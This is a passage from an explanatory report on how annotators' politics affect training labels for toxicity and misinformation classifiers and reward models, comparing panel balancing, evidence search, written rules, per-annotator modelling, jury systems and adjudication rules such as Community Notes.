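|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parties only | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Weerasooriya and colleagues' final pool | 35% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Users of a left-leaning site | 50% | 30% | 20% | 56% |
| Users of a right-leaning site | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |

A classifier that learned these shares and used a cut-off of 0.5 would flag all such comments on the left-leaning site and none on the right-leaning one, even though each target accurately represents some group of people.

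Equal party shares are easy to explain, and neither party can complain of being outnumbered. They make less sense where one party has far more supporters. Matching the electorate's party shares solves that problem and suits rules that a public body imposes on everyone. But the electorate leaves out teenagers and foreigners, who also use the platforms, and includes many people who don't use them.

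Users have a good claim to set the standard for offensive language, because they have to read the comments. But the rules also affect who stays. If conservatives leave a site because it removes their posts, a panel that matches the remaining users will lean further left, and its labels may lead the site to remove more conservative posts.

The people a comment targets may know the most about the harm it does, but a representative panel will seldom include them. If a group makes up 2% of the population, only about 11% of random six-person panels will have a member. *ModelCitizens* therefore collected half of its six ratings per post from members of the targeted group and half from outsiders. But labels also affect the people whose posts are removed. When raters misjudge African American English, for example, they harm its speakers, and a panel chosen to represent the post's targets may not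 include any.

How a panel is balanced or weighted should depend on what the label is supposed to mean. A label meaning "most people here would find this offensive" requires a sample of users, while for "this demeans Muslims," Muslims' judgments should carry special weight. The accuracy of a "false" label, however, doesn't depend on what share of any population believes the claim.

### Countries with many parties

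Party quotas become impractical when there are many parties. Reserving six places for each of ten parties would take a panel of 60. A team could instead group people by their position on a left–right scale or, like van der Velden and colleagues, measure each person's distance from the party under discussion. A single scale can still group people who disagree about immigration, religion or the European Union.

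Balancing a panel by politics would also miss other differences that matter. In van der Velden and colleagues' experiments, people who knew more about politics were more likely to read a position into a vague sentence. A politically balanced panel could still consist mostly of such people.

Allen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other countries, partly because the two American parties are roughly equal in size. Elsewhere, a crowd that matches the population might let a majority approve falsehoods about an ethnic minority. Giving every group an equal share of the crowd would prevent that, but a tiny party would then have as much influence as the largest one.

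### The privacy of political data

To balance a panel, a team has to collect data on raters' politics, which could harm them if it leaked, especially where people face reprisals for their views. European data protection law gives political opinions special protection. Eckman and colleagues note that releasing raters' characteristics, or even weights based on them, can raise confidentiality concerns. In the example above, anyone who sees a weight of 2.73 knows that the rater is an Independent.

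Publishing only each group's total for a comment protects annotators more, unless the panel has one person per group, because the Republican total is then a single Republican's answer. Teams can keep party records separate from the ratings and let outside researchers analyse them under supervision. This makes it harder for the public to verify that the panel is balanced, and public trust is one of the main reasons for balancing it.

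### Whether balance gives error equal standing

If one party is more often wrong about a subject, giving it half the places on a panel may make the labels less accurate. Suppose one false claim helps Republicans and another helps Democrats. For each claim, 70% of the party it hurts and 20% of the party it helps recognise that it is false.

| Share calling the claim false | Suits Republicans | Suits Democrats |
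|---|---|---|
| Pilot pool, Democrats and Republicans only | 57% | 33% |
| Balanced pool | 45% | 45% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the left-leaning pool catches the claim that favors Republicans but misses the one that favors Democrats. The balanced pool misses both claims, so it treats them alike.

Allen and colleagues' results suggest that the loss is usually smaller than this, since their balanced crowds did about as well as all-Democratic ones. But the study used average ratings of many articles, so a small overall difference could hide larger ones on subjects such as vaccines.

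In this example, lowering the cut-off to 40% would let the balanced pool catch both false claims. But it would also mislabel any true claim that more than 40% of raters disbelieved, so the team can choose a sensible cut-off only by testing it on claims that evidence has already shown to be true or false.

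## Changing the task: evidence, written rules and the annotator's role

Besides balancing a panel, a team can change the question or what raters do before they answer it. Asking raters to look for evidence can correct factual mistakes, and giving them a written rule can stop them from relying on their own opinions.

### Searching before judging

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) collected 374 news-like articles and had liberal and conservative crowd workers judge how misleading 368 of them were. Some workers only viewed the article. Others also searched for evidence and supplied a link to the best they found. A third group reviewed links that the searchers had found instead of searching themselves.

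The researchers correlated the liberals' ratings with the conservatives'. One minus the square of each correlation is the proportion of the variation in ratings that the two sides did not share.

| Task | Correlation between liberals and conservatives | Variation not shared |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 0.819 | 33% |
| Own search | 0.876 | 23% |
| Links others had found | 0.904 | 18% |

By this measure, searching removed about 29% of the disagreement and reviewing links removed about 44%. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to politics. If research makes individual raters more careful, each side's ratings will contain less random variation, which will raise the correlation even if the partisan gap stays the same.

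The task that produced the most agreement between the parties did not produce the best judgments. Resnick and colleagues measured how closely crowds and panels of three journalists matched the ratings of another journalist. Crowds of sixteen or more did better than the panels, but only when the workers had done their own searches. This is probably because people who review the same links can all be misled by the same poor source, whereas people who search separately make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

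Resnick told the University of Michigan School of Information that crowds could reasonably stand in for journalists only if they search for evidence before judging. Allen and colleagues' crowds did well without searching, but they only had to match the level of agreement between individual fact-checkers, whereas Resnick's crowds had to beat three journalists combined.

### What searching can't settle

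Searching helps most when raters disagree because some don't know an easily checked fact, such as how a senator voted. The results were weaker for political articles, where a remedy is most needed. Correlation can also be high even when there is a constant gap between the parties' ratings, or when a crowd rates every article too high.

Raters may also search in different places. PsyPost's *Conservatives and liberals tend to engage in different evidence gathering strategies* reports on a study in which people's politics helped predict how they looked for evidence. Participants also varied in how often they consulted experts and sources that shared their views. They chose from a fixed list, so the study doesn't show how people behave with a search engine. Timing also matters, because a search in the first hours after a false story appears may mostly return copies of it.

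When a text is vague, background knowledge can increase disagreement. Van der Velden and colleagues cite earlier research in which coders read the same sentence as supporting immigration if it came from a left-wing party and opposing it if it came from a populist right-wing one. A rater who looks up a party's record may be more likely to make this mistake. Evidence also cannot settle whether a platform should remove a claim that all the raters know is false.

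### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Searching for evidence is less useful for toxicity labels, because raters can know all the relevant facts about a post and still disagree about whether it is offensive. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of handling this disagreement. Descriptive annotation asks for raters' own views and treats their answers as survey responses. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply a written rule, whether or not they agree with it.

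The researchers tested the difference on 200 tweets that had divided earlier annotators. They randomly split 60 UK workers on Mechanical Turk into three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question but received only a one-sentence definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group.

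| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Rule with short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. The control group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that its members fell back on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines improved agreement substantially. However, the researchers did not record anyone's politics, so the experiment shows that rules can reduce disagreement in general but leaves open whether they reduce disagreement between parties.

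Röttger and colleagues classify the toxicity studies by Sap and by Kumar as strongly descriptive, meaning that they encouraged annotators to use their own judgment. The political differences in those studies may therefore be larger than a company that gives annotators a detailed manual would see.

### One post, two questions

Suppose raters see a post that reads, "Illegals are parasites. Send them all back." A descriptive version of the question would be:

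*Do you personally find this post offensive? Please give your own opinion, even if you think other people would disagree.*

A prescriptive version might be:

*Does this post break the following rule? Posts must not compare people to animals, dirt or disease because of their race, religion or national origin. Please ignore whether you personally find the post offensive.*

One rater may answer no to the first question because they want stricter border controls, and another may answer yes because their parents are immigrants. Neither reason counts under the rule. Raters also no longer have to decide how rude a post must be to count as offensive, since "parasites" plainly compares people to animals.

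But raters can still disagree about whom the post attacks. A rater who hears "illegals" as an insult to Latin Americans will think the post targets national origin. Another may take the word to mean anyone who broke immigration law and conclude that the rule doesn't apply. Both are trying to follow the rule, but their politics may well influence which reading seems natural to them.

*The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* tested whether political differences persist when annotators follow written instructions. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,013 Americans, balanced by politics and gender, to identify arguments in 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage. Each person followed one of four sets of guidelines adapted from earlier research. Under three of them, liberals and conservatives labelled the sentences significantly differently,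 and conservative men marked the most as arguments. There was no significant difference under the fourth, which asked only for opinionated claims and didn't require annotators to consider how a claim related to the topic.

More complex guidelines did not always produce a larger gap, so a team can't assume that a simpler rule will be more neutral. Even under the guidelines with no significant gap, agreement was not high, because the two sides marked similar numbers of sentences but often different ones. Some of that disagreement is ordinary variation between individuals, since only one person from each combination of politics and gender rated a given sentence under each set of guidelines. The annotators were also spotting arguments rather than judging offence, so the study is better evidence that the wording of a rule can change a political gap than of how large the gap would be for toxicity.

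### How the choice moves to the people who write the rule

The team could settle the dispute over "illegals" by stating whether immigration status is a protected trait. Either answer would increase agreement among raters, but both are political decisions.

Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans personally find the post offensive, but that 90% of raters in each party apply the rule as written once it is explicit. The table shows how often a majority of a five-person panel would flag the post.

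| Instruction | All-Democratic panel | All-Republican panel |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 84% | 16% |
| Apply a rule that protects immigration status | 99% | 99% |
| Apply a rule that does not protect it | 1% | 1% |

Under either rule, the raters' party no longer affects the labels, so recruiting more Republicans or more Democrats won't change them. But changing a few words in the rule reverses nearly every label, and the usual quality checks won't reveal this, because raters agree with each other equally well under both rules.

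Real definitions have a smaller effect than this, but it can still be larger than the effect of raters' politics. For *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. They randomly gave participants different definitions of each kind. For bias in language, one definition concerned slanted word choice, another concerned grammar that hides who did something, and a third concerned demeaning labels. Average ratings differed by up to about 0.8 points depending on the definition, while the estimated effect of political orientation was at most 0.1 points in either direction.

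That comparison may make the definitions look more effective than they are. If the limit of 0.1 applies to each step on the study's eight-point political scale, the most liberal and most conservative participants could still differ by up to 0.7 points. The choice of definition also mattered much less for political bias, where it changed average ratings by at most 0.19 points.

Longer definitions barely helped raters agree. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 with the short definitions and 0.40 with the long ones, which added explanation and examples but did not cover borderline cases. Röttger's control group also had a definition without further guidance, and its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did. Raters probably need decisions about difficult cases more than a fuller definition. The guideline writers' politics can also have the most influence on those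 decisions, such as whether "illegals" refers to national origin.

The people who write the rules may have even more influence when the annotator is a language model. Changing the definition of bias in language moved GPT-4o's average rating by about 1.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 1.1, compared with 0.8 for people. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people combine a definition with their everyday understanding of bias, while models follow the wording more literally. A model may therefore be good at applying rules consistently, but that includes one-sided rules.

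Unlike unwritten opinions, a written rule is something outsiders can read and object to, provided the company publishes it. Röttger and colleagues note that a 300-page set of Facebook's moderation guidelines reached the public in 2021 through a whistleblower. Teams can also record which part of the rule each rater relied on, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If the company later decided that immigration status should not be protected, it could review only the labels that depended on that clause.

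### Three roles for annotators

Whether the people who write the rules should have this much influence depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority, making their decisions binding on the designers because of whom the raters represent. The table applies these roles to political identity and separates the two kinds of evidence.

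| Role | Recruiting by political identity | Raters who dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Unnecessary; choose people who judge as the designers would | Correct or remove them |
| Evidence about a fact | Choose people for their knowledge, from varied backgrounds if these add knowledge | Check their reasons and overrule them if they are wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Match the community's political mix | Keep their answers, because the split is part of the result |
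| Exercising authority | Draw a random, representative group | Keep them on the panel, even if they lose the vote |

Prescriptive annotation usually gives raters the first role. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they generally rejected annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A test like that can filter people by politics. Suppose 40% of the test questions are political, and everyone agrees with the researchers on 90% of the others. An applicant who shares the researchers' view on 80% of the political questions scores 86% and passes. One who shares it on 40% scores 70% and fails. If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, the test is working as intended, but the resulting labels can't serve as evidence of what the public thinks.

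Resnick's crowds supplied evidence about facts. For this role, a Republican who has checked the record is more useful than one who hasn't, and the share of Republicans on the panel doesn't matter in itself. A politically mixed panel can still help if each side notices errors that the other misses.

Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so raters should supply evidence about what the community thinks. A team collecting labels could ask raters for their own views or ask them what most people would think. Asking for their own views seems safer, because Weerasooriya and colleagues' raters were bad at predicting which comments about abortion would offend Democrats. Removing raters for giving unusual answers would make the community look more united than it is.

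Coyne recommends giving raters authority over political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the election has a factual answer, but argues that refusing to give it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. One objection is that a representative panel could vote to withhold a true answer. Coyne's broader advice to divide annotation into separate questions offers a partial solution. A team could use evidence to determine who won and let the panel decide only whether the chatbot should discuss it. This would prevent the panel from approving a false answer, but the panel could still vote to withhold the true one.

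Few existing annotator pools would have such authority. People who sign up for paid tasks are not a random sample of the public, and party quotas correct only their political mix. The company would also have to agree to be bound by the result. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they lose on some issues and win on others. But in a pool that leans left, conservatives could lose on the same kinds of post every time.

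Coyne argues that raters can't both have authority of their own and extend the designers' judgment, because their authority depends on their independence, and screening them for agreement with the designers removes it. A company that recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, then dropped those who failed a test based on its own answers, could present its own political judgment as the public's. Coyne warns that this would make the company seem less responsible for harmful answers than it is.

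## Modelling annotators separately instead of averaging them

Quotas, weights and written rules change the ratings that go into a label. If a team then combines those ratings before training, the training data still omits the annotators' disagreement. Disagreement modelling keeps each annotator's ratings separate during training, so the team can decide afterwards whose judgments should count.

### Soft labels

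The simplest method replaces the single label with a soft label, the share of raters who chose each answer. If two of five raters flag the comment about the gun law, its label is 0.4 instead of "harmless". Training then pushes the classifier's score towards 0.4. Using all five ratings as separate training examples gives the same result.

Soft labels avoid the exaggeration of majority voting. They push the classifier's score for the earlier comment, which 75% of people would flag, towards 0.75 instead of the 0.9 that five-person votes produce. A platform could then remove only comments that nearly everyone objects to and send contested ones to a moderator.

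But soft labels still reflect the pool's political lean. In the earlier example of a comment that divides the parties, the soft label averages 0.59 in the Mechanical Turk pilot's pool and would average 0.41 if the two parties' shares of the pool were swapped. Like a reward model's score gap, a soft label also doesn't show who disagreed. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that decision-makers need to know how many people disagree, who they are and why they disagree.

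### One output for each annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built a classifier that predicts each annotator's label. A shared language model, BERT, turns a post into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. Training on a post adjusts the shared model and the output layers of the people who labelled it. For a new post, the classifier predicts every annotator's label, and the team can take a majority vote of all or some of the predictions.

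The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three annotators labelling each post.

| Design | F1 against majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| A shared model with a layer for each annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

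The shared model was more accurate than the usual model, which is trained on majority labels, and took little longer to train. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts that contained slurs or the names of social groups, but it missed more hateful ones. For example, it missed "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which the usual model had caught and every annotator who saw it had marked as hateful. Raising the usual model's cut-off for flagging a post might have produced some of the same improvement.

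Disagreement among the predicted votes can also warn of likely mistakes. The shared model's predictions were typically about as divided as an 18-person vote with one dissenter when it was right, and closer to one with four dissenters when it was wrong. But a simpler model that predicted only the amount of disagreement matched the real disagreement about equally well, so a team that only wants a warning doesn't need a separate layer for each annotator.

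This design needs a lot of data from each annotator. The Gab annotators each labelled about 4,800 posts on average. On a second dataset of Reddit comments, labelled for emotion by 82 people, the shared model beat the usual one on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never applied a given emotion label in the training data, so their layers had no positive examples to learn from. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, the shared model beat the usual one on four emotions, although the two models' ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

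*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) addresses the shortage of data by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group. Its methods outperformed both majority voting and models of individual annotators, and needed less computing than the individual models. Grouping people by their ratings also avoids assuming that everyone in a party thinks alike. But the groups may not match parties, so a team that wants to know how Republicans would judge a post would still have to ask its annotators about their politics.

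### Moving the cut-off

Another option is to keep the same classifier but change the score at which it hides a comment. Kumar and colleagues asked each participant whether they would personally want to see each of about twenty comments. They used the answers to find the best cut-off for Perspective's scores for everyone together, for each demographic group and for each person.

| Cut-off chosen for | Accuracy |
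|---|---|
| Everyone | 37% |
| Each political group | 37% |
| Each age group | 44% |
| Each person | 68% |

The 86% improvement from personal tuning therefore started from a very low baseline, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs to maximise F1, and the shared one hid many comments that participants wanted to see. They also appear to have tested each personal cut-off on the same comments they used to choose it, which would overstate its accuracy on new comments. For about 22% of participants, the best cut-off was zero, which hides every comment.

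Setting a separate cut-off for each political group did not improve results, which fits the finding that liberals and conservatives in this study called similar shares of comments toxic. A cut-off changes how many comments the system hides but not the order of their scores, so it can't help people who object to different kinds of comment. For example, any cut-off that hides an insult aimed at Republicans, which Perspective scored 0.48, also hides "holy shit, you are perfect!", which it scored 0.83. Every rater found the compliment harmless, and participants considered the insult much more toxic.

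### Predicting a jury's verdict

Gordon and colleagues built a system that lets its user choose whose judgments to follow. They trained it on Kumar and colleagues' ratings, using methods from recommender systems that predict which films a viewer will like. The system combines information about the comment, the rater and the rater's groups to predict how that person would score the comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

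The user chooses the composition of a jury, for example six liberals and six conservatives. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their scores and averages them. In the evaluation, it repeated this for 100 juries of the same composition and took the median of their averages, so that a few unusual juries would have little effect. A median of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counted as toxic.

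Suppose the system predicts that a post mocking gun owners would get an average score of 0.8 from liberals and 1.5 from conservatives. The table shows the results for three juries, assuming that individual scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Jury | Typical average | Verdict | Sampled juries above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 liberals, 9 conservatives | 1.33 | Toxic | 87% |
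| 6 liberals, 6 conservatives | 1.15 | Toxic | 70% |
| 9 liberals, 3 conservatives | 0.98 | Not toxic | 47% |

Replacing one liberal on the last jury with a conservative would raise its average to 1.03 and reverse the verdict. The system can search for altered juries like this one, which Gordon and colleagues call counterfactual juries. It can also report how often the sampled juries disagreed, which matters here because nearly half of the mostly liberal juries would have called the post toxic.

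To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit, and could analyse the juries chosen by 16 of them. On average, these juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. The raters had disagreed more about those comments than about the rest.

That figure doesn't measure the effect of changing a jury's politics. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool, but their shares of liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly from the pool's. The comparison also changed the model. The jury system was more accurate than the standard classifier even at predicting the average rating from the people who had judged a comment, so the two would probably have disagreed on some comments whatever the jury. A direct test would run a mostly liberal jury and a mostly conservative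 one through the same system and count the verdicts that differed.

### Limited data and stereotyping

Most people in the jury system's training data had rated only about twenty comments, so the system has to predict their other ratings using what it learned from similar raters. A conservative who strongly objects to racist posts might have rated only one or two of them. If the system relies too heavily on other conservatives' ratings, it will predict a more lenient score than that person would give, and the jury will reflect a stereotype of conservatives instead of that person's views.

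Gordon and colleagues measured how much the system depends on group information. On comments not used in training, a standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points on the 0–4 scale. The average error was 0.81 for a version given the raters' groups but not their identities, and 0.61 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which is consistent with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that ID numbers predict ratings better than demographic details do.

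An average error of 0.61 is still large when a difference of 0.1 can decide a verdict. Some errors cancel out across a jury, but shared ones don't. If the system underestimates how toxic conservatives find a certain kind of post, adding more conservative seats will make the jury's verdict less accurate. Like quotas and weights, the system can't correct for differences between conservative raters and other conservatives.

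These juries also don't deliberate. The annotators being modelled never see the new comment or hear each other's reasons, and the system has no record of whether they have changed their minds since they rated the original comments.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

Researchers can also train a separate reward model for each group of raters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this without asking raters about their identity. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its own raters' choices and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

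The developer then has to train one chatbot on several sets of scores. Let R_u be the average score that group *u*'s reward model gives the chatbot's answers. Two possible objectives are:

average: maximise the sum of (group's share × R_u) − λ × KL

max-min: maximise the lowest R_u − λ × KL

As before, the KL term penalises drifting from the earlier chatbot. Chakraborty and colleagues use the max-min objective, so each training step improves the answers for whichever group is currently worst off.

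Suppose group A supplies 70% of the raters and group B 30%, and each group's reward model scores three answers about voter ID laws as follows. If we ignore the KL penalty, the preferred answer is the one with the highest score in the relevant column.

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: The laws are racist | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| 2: The laws are fair | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 3 |
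| 3: Arguments on both sides | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |

Answer 1 has the highest average, while answer 3 is the max-min choice. If the groups' shares were swapped, answer 2 would have the highest average, but answer 3 would still be the max-min choice. Having more raters from one group therefore doesn't directly affect the max-min choice, provided there are enough raters from each group to learn its preferences.

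Max-min assumes scores from different groups are comparable, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't guarantee. Adding 5 to all of group A's scores would leave every prediction about group A's choices unchanged, but answer 2 would now have scores of 8 and 9, and max-min would prefer it. Developers therefore need a common reference point, which they can create by, for example, setting each group's score for the original chatbot's answers to zero. Even then, one group's scores may be more spread out because its members choose more consistently, which doesn't necessarily mean they care more.

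A very small group can also decide the outcome. If a third group with 2% of the raters scored the three answers 0, 4 and 1, max-min would switch from answer 3 to answer 2. That may be reasonable if the group faces serious harm, but much less so if its members reject any answer that mentions the other side. The number of groups the developer models can also change the result.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments show that a single reward model can predict a minority's choices poorly. When two simulated groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

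The evidence that max-min solves the problem is weaker. In one test, GPT-4 judged chatbot answers by each group's preferences. The max-min chatbot beat the original chatbot 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. A chatbot trained on a single reward from equal-sized groups beat the original 56% and 52% of the time. With only 50 test prompts, the improvement could be due to chance.

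None of the simulated disagreements were political. In another experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other short ones, so a short positive review could satisfy both. People who disagree about voter ID laws may not find a compromise so easily. According to *MPO* (2025), competing objectives can also make max-min training unstable, and training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

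*Distributional Preference Learning* instead replaces the single score with a distribution of possible scores. Suppose half of raters would score an answer at 2 and half at −2. Its average is 0, the same as an answer everyone finds mediocre, but the wide distribution shows that it is divisive. A model can learn the difference from comparisons with other answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the divisive answer would beat an answer everyone scores at 1 about 39% of the time, while the mediocre one would beat it only 27% of the time. A developer could use the distribution to avoid divisive answers, but it wouldn't show which group objected.

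### Does keeping disagreement make a chatbot less toxic?

Ali and colleagues also used their participants' toxicity ratings to test five ways of handling disagreement when training chatbots with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained chatbots' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The last column gives the number of ratings or labels available for training. The figure for full consensus is an estimate from the 85.3% of responses on which raters disagreed.

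| Method | Fall in toxicity | Ratings or labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| Use one rater per response | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping every rating was about 53% more effective than majority voting, and that disagreement between raters is informative. But keeping every rating also gave the chatbot about three times as many training ratings as majority voting, and about twenty times as many as requiring full consensus. They report no comparison that keeps all the disagreement but matches the amount of data.

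The one-rater method is a partial check because it uses individual ratings without combining them. With 1,761 ratings, it did slightly worse than majority voting, so some of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from having more of them. A better control would keep all the ratings for a random third of the responses, which would preserve the disagreement and bring the total close to 1,761.

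Averaging did much better than majority voting with the same number of labels, so the amount of data can't easily explain the gap. But majority voting was at a disadvantage because, with about three raters and five possible answers, all three will often choose different ones, and the researchers broke ties at random. That makes majority voting similar to picking one rater, which would explain why those two methods had such close results. A vote between "toxic" and "not toxic" would produce far fewer ties.

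Averaging also achieved most of the benefit of keeping every rating, even though it discards the record of who disagreed. The experiment is therefore a good argument against crude voting on a five-point scale, but weak evidence for modelling annotators separately. It also used GPT-4o-mini to score how toxic the answers were, which doesn't show whether the chatbots represented conservatives' or liberals' views more faithfully.

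### Whether a rater's scores track severity

Models of individual raters depend on how each person uses the rating scale. One rater might give a 4 only to threats, while another gives it to anything mildly rude. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring responsiveness to severity, or how well a person's scores distinguish more serious violations from less serious ones.

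Their measure has two parts. The first is whether the share of real violations rises with each step up the rater's scale. If 10% of the items a rater scores at 1 are violations, 50% of those at 2, and 30% of those at 3, the fall from 50% to 30% counts against the rater. The second is essentially the chance that the rater scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. The researchers combine the two with a harmonic mean, so a rater needs to do well on both.

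A team could model annotators separately to find careful raters in every political group, or to spot people who choose numbers almost at random. The team could also see when two groups use the scale differently. If conservatives mostly choose 0 or 4 and liberals stay near the middle, a conservative juror will usually move a jury's average further than a liberal one.

But someone has to decide which items are real violations, and Mishra and colleagues rely on either trained raters who follow guidelines or the rest of the crowd. In a left-leaning pool, a conservative who consistently applies a different standard could seem unresponsive to severity and be removed. Comparing conservatives both with each other and with the whole crowd would help a team tell careless ratings from political disagreement.

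### Choosing the jury

Modelling annotators separately lets a team see how the choice of raters affects a label, but someone still has to choose the raters. Most of the moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and most also gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. These aims can conflict, as they do when a team chooses a target population for quotas or weights.

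The jury's makeup can also change with the subject of the post. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving women more seats for posts about sexual harassment and Black jurors more seats for posts about racism. For political posts, the verdict could depend on how a team defines the subject. A post about armed teachers might get a jury with extra gun owners if the team files it under gun rights, or extra parents if the team files it under school safety.

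Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use a jury to avoid responsibility for their policies, and that a user could deliberately leave out a relevant group. They recommend that organisations publish their juries' composition and let outsiders try alternatives. This would show whether a disputed verdict depends on one or two seats, although the platform would still control who fills them.

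## Rules for settling disagreement between annotators

A team that models its annotators separately must still make a single decision from their judgments, such as whether to attach a correction to a post. An adjudication rule determines which label stands when annotators disagree. The table compares five such rules, applied to ratings of whether a fact-checking note is helpful.

| Rule | What a note needs to count as helpful | Who can block it | If no label qualifies |
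|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Approval from more than half of raters | Half of the raters | The team breaks the tie or collects more ratings |
| Supermajority | Approval from a larger share, such as 84% | Just over 16% of raters | The note stays unlabelled |
| Expert adjudication | An expert's approval | The expert | The post stays as it is |
| Max-min agreement | Enough approval in every group | Enough members of any one group | The note stays unlabelled |
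| Bridging | A high score after allowing for raters' viewpoints | Either side, by rejecting the note or not rating it | The note stays hidden and can collect more ratings |

### Votes and experts

A majority vote nearly always produces a label, but it lets the side with more raters decide. Twitter started with a rule of this kind in Birdwatch, the pilot of Community Notes. According to Poynter (2021), a note at first needed three ratings and a score of 0.5. In February 2021, Twitter raised the requirements to five ratings and a score of 0.84, and only 126 of nearly 2,700 notes met them.

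A higher threshold protects a political minority only if its members supply enough of the ratings. Suppose every left-wing rater approves of a note and every right-wing rater rejects it. The note fails the 84% test if right-wing raters are 20% of the panel, but passes if they are 10%. The test also doesn't account for the objectors' politics, so a note with 80% approval fails whether they all belong to one party or are split evenly between both.

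With expert adjudication, neither side can win by having more raters. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes how this worked at Meta, which began paying professional fact-checkers in 2016. The fact-checkers assessed posts that they, Meta's algorithms or its users had picked out, and Meta then reduced the reach of those they judged false, altered or partly false.

There are far more posts than experts can check. Experts also disagree with each other, as they did in Allen and colleagues' study, so a team of several experts still needs a rule for combining their verdicts. And people on both political sides need to trust them. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's US fact-checking programme and called the fact-checkers "too politically biased".

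### Agreement in every group

Max-min agreement gives a statement the approval rate of the group that likes it least. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, write it as:

a_min(s) = the smallest a(s, G) across all groups G

Here a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. Suppose 90% of left-wing raters and 10% of right-wing raters find note A helpful, while 60% of each side find note B helpful. Note A scores 10%, the lower of its two shares, and note B scores 60%. As with max-min training of reward models, adding raters from one side doesn't change the result.

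Konya and colleagues used this rule with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. The researchers selected the statements with the broadest support, used a language model to combine them into clearer ones, and put the results to a final vote. Every final statement had at least 84% support on each side.

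That is impressive agreement during a war, but peacebuilders are probably more willing to agree than the public is. They could also keep looking for statements everyone accepted, whereas annotators have to label the post in front of them, even if no wording of the label would satisfy both sides.

The rule also becomes less reliable when there are many groups. Suppose 70% of every group would approve of a note, and the team asks ten people from each. With two groups, there is about a 9% chance that fewer than half of those asked in at least one group will approve. With ten groups, the chance rises to 38%, even though most people in every group would approve. Konya and colleagues recognised this danger and used a version of the Community Notes algorithm to find further statements that max-min agreement might have missed.

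### How Community Notes scores a note

To use max-min agreement, a team must know which group each rater belongs to. Community Notes instead infers from the ratings which raters tend to disagree with each other.

Contributors can rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

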